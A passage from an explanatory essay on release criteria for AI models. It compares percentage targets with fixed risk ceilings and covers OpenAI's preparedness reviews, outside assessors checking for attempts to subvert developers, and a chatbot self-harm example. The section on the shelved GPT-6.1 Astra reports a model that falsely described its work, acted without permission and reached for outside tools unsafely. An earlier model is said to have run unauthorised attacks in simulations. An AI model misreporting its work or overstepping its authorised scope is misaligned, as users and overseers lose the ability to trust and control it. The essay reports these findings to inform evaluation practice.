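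The veto and the automatic pause are consequences OpenAI has stated in advance, whereas many percentage targets have no stated consequences. The dissent report is also a good idea because it makes someone responsible for finding mistakes. But a procedure doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. The Preparedness Framework leaves that to judgement too, since OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

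By November, OpenAI had extended its reviews beyond training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release. OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

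- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

These are better starting points than a percentage, because it's fairly clear what would count against them. A single confirmed attempt during internal use would disprove the third claim, however much the average rate had fallen. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

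The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires developers to decide whether risks are acceptable before they go ahead. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a document on the website of the AI evaluation organisation METR, sets out such a process. The developer compares its assessment with predefined tiers of risk, checks how well its safeguards work, and adds safety margins for uncertainty. It proceeds with development, release or use only if it judges the risk acceptable. An August 2025 version applies this judgement to each risk separately and to the overall risk. A safety margin has much the same effect as requiring a whole interval to be below a ceiling, because a less certain result has to be better to pass.

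These documents mostly concern catastrophes. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices fit the EU code and Californian law. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chatbot team could use the same method, but it would have to find its ceiling for self-harm elsewhere.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it in September after internal tests. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether a model follows people's instructions and intended goals. It sometimes gave users a false account of what it had done, carried on with tasks without asking permission, and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves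 next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work to users.

The press reports don't give failure rates or a cut-off, so we can't tell how far the model fell short, whether the difference from its predecessor could be due to chance, or whether OpenAI had set the cut-off before it saw the results. But the decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release because of a safety test.

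The model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before it had finished a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A model that works harder to get past obstacles may also be more likely to get past those that users set deliberately, and Jain said the right balance is difficult to find. The model might have passed if OpenAI had judged it only by the reduction in unfinished tasks.

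A non-inferiority margin would also be useful here. OpenAI could have required the new model to be almost as good as GPT-6 Astra at staying within its scope. But that wouldn't have been enough on its own, because the UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI would also have needed a fixed ceiling, which doesn't loosen when the previous model gets worse.

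Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and to use the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, with further training that rewards the right behaviour. If the company uses the tests the model failed to guide that training, it will need new tests to find out whether the training worked.

### Cost, delay and complexity

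Strict criteria cost money. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Tighter security in its research systems also brought significant costs and delays. The chatbot team's criterion would be much cheaper. If two clinicians each spend two minutes on each of 2,600 replies, the review takes about 170 hours of their time. That's still a lot for a small company, and far too much for a minor change to the chatbot's tone.

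Adding conditions also makes it more likely that a good model will fail. If a model has a 90% chance of meeting each of three independent conditions, it has a 73% chance of meeting all three. The team can reduce this risk by using larger tests or by dropping conditions that wouldn't change its decision.

A developer that waits for better evidence may lose customers to one that doesn't. In November 2026, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common standards would reduce that disadvantage, but until they exist each developer has to decide how much business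 it is willing to lose.

Complexity is the hardest objection to answer. A team that fails a criterion with 13 parts can dispute the correction for missed replies or the definition of a harmless request, and few outsiders could follow the argument. A flat 70% target is crude, but anyone can see that a 66% reduction misses it. The simple target is better if a company will enforce it but ignore a complicated one.

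The company can deal with much of the complexity before the test, though. For the chatbot, the rules for intervals amount to three limits: 172 bad replies, 11 severe ones and, if the old model refuses 250 harmless requests, about 300 refusals. The company can publish these limits in advance and have the outside evaluator announce the counts. People could still argue about the ceilings, but they wouldn't need statistics to see whether the model had met them.

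### When a simple percentage is enough

Most changes to a chatbot don't need a criterion like this. Suppose the team wants fewer condescending replies and compares two system prompts. The detector flags 20% of 1,000 replies with the first prompt and 6% of 1,000 with the second, a reduction of 70% with an interval of 61% to 77%. Someone reads 50 replies from each and agrees with the detector about nearly all of them. That is enough evidence to switch prompts, because condescending replies are common enough to count, the team ran the same test on both prompts, and nobody had trained the model on the detector. If the team is wrong, some users will be annoyed, and the team can switch back the same afternoon.

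A percentage is also enough to decide which of several fixes to test more carefully. In both cases, the team should report the two rates along with the percentage, and claim only that flags fell on that test. To tell parents or a regulator that the chatbot is safe for suicidal teenagers, the team needs a ceiling and much better evidence.
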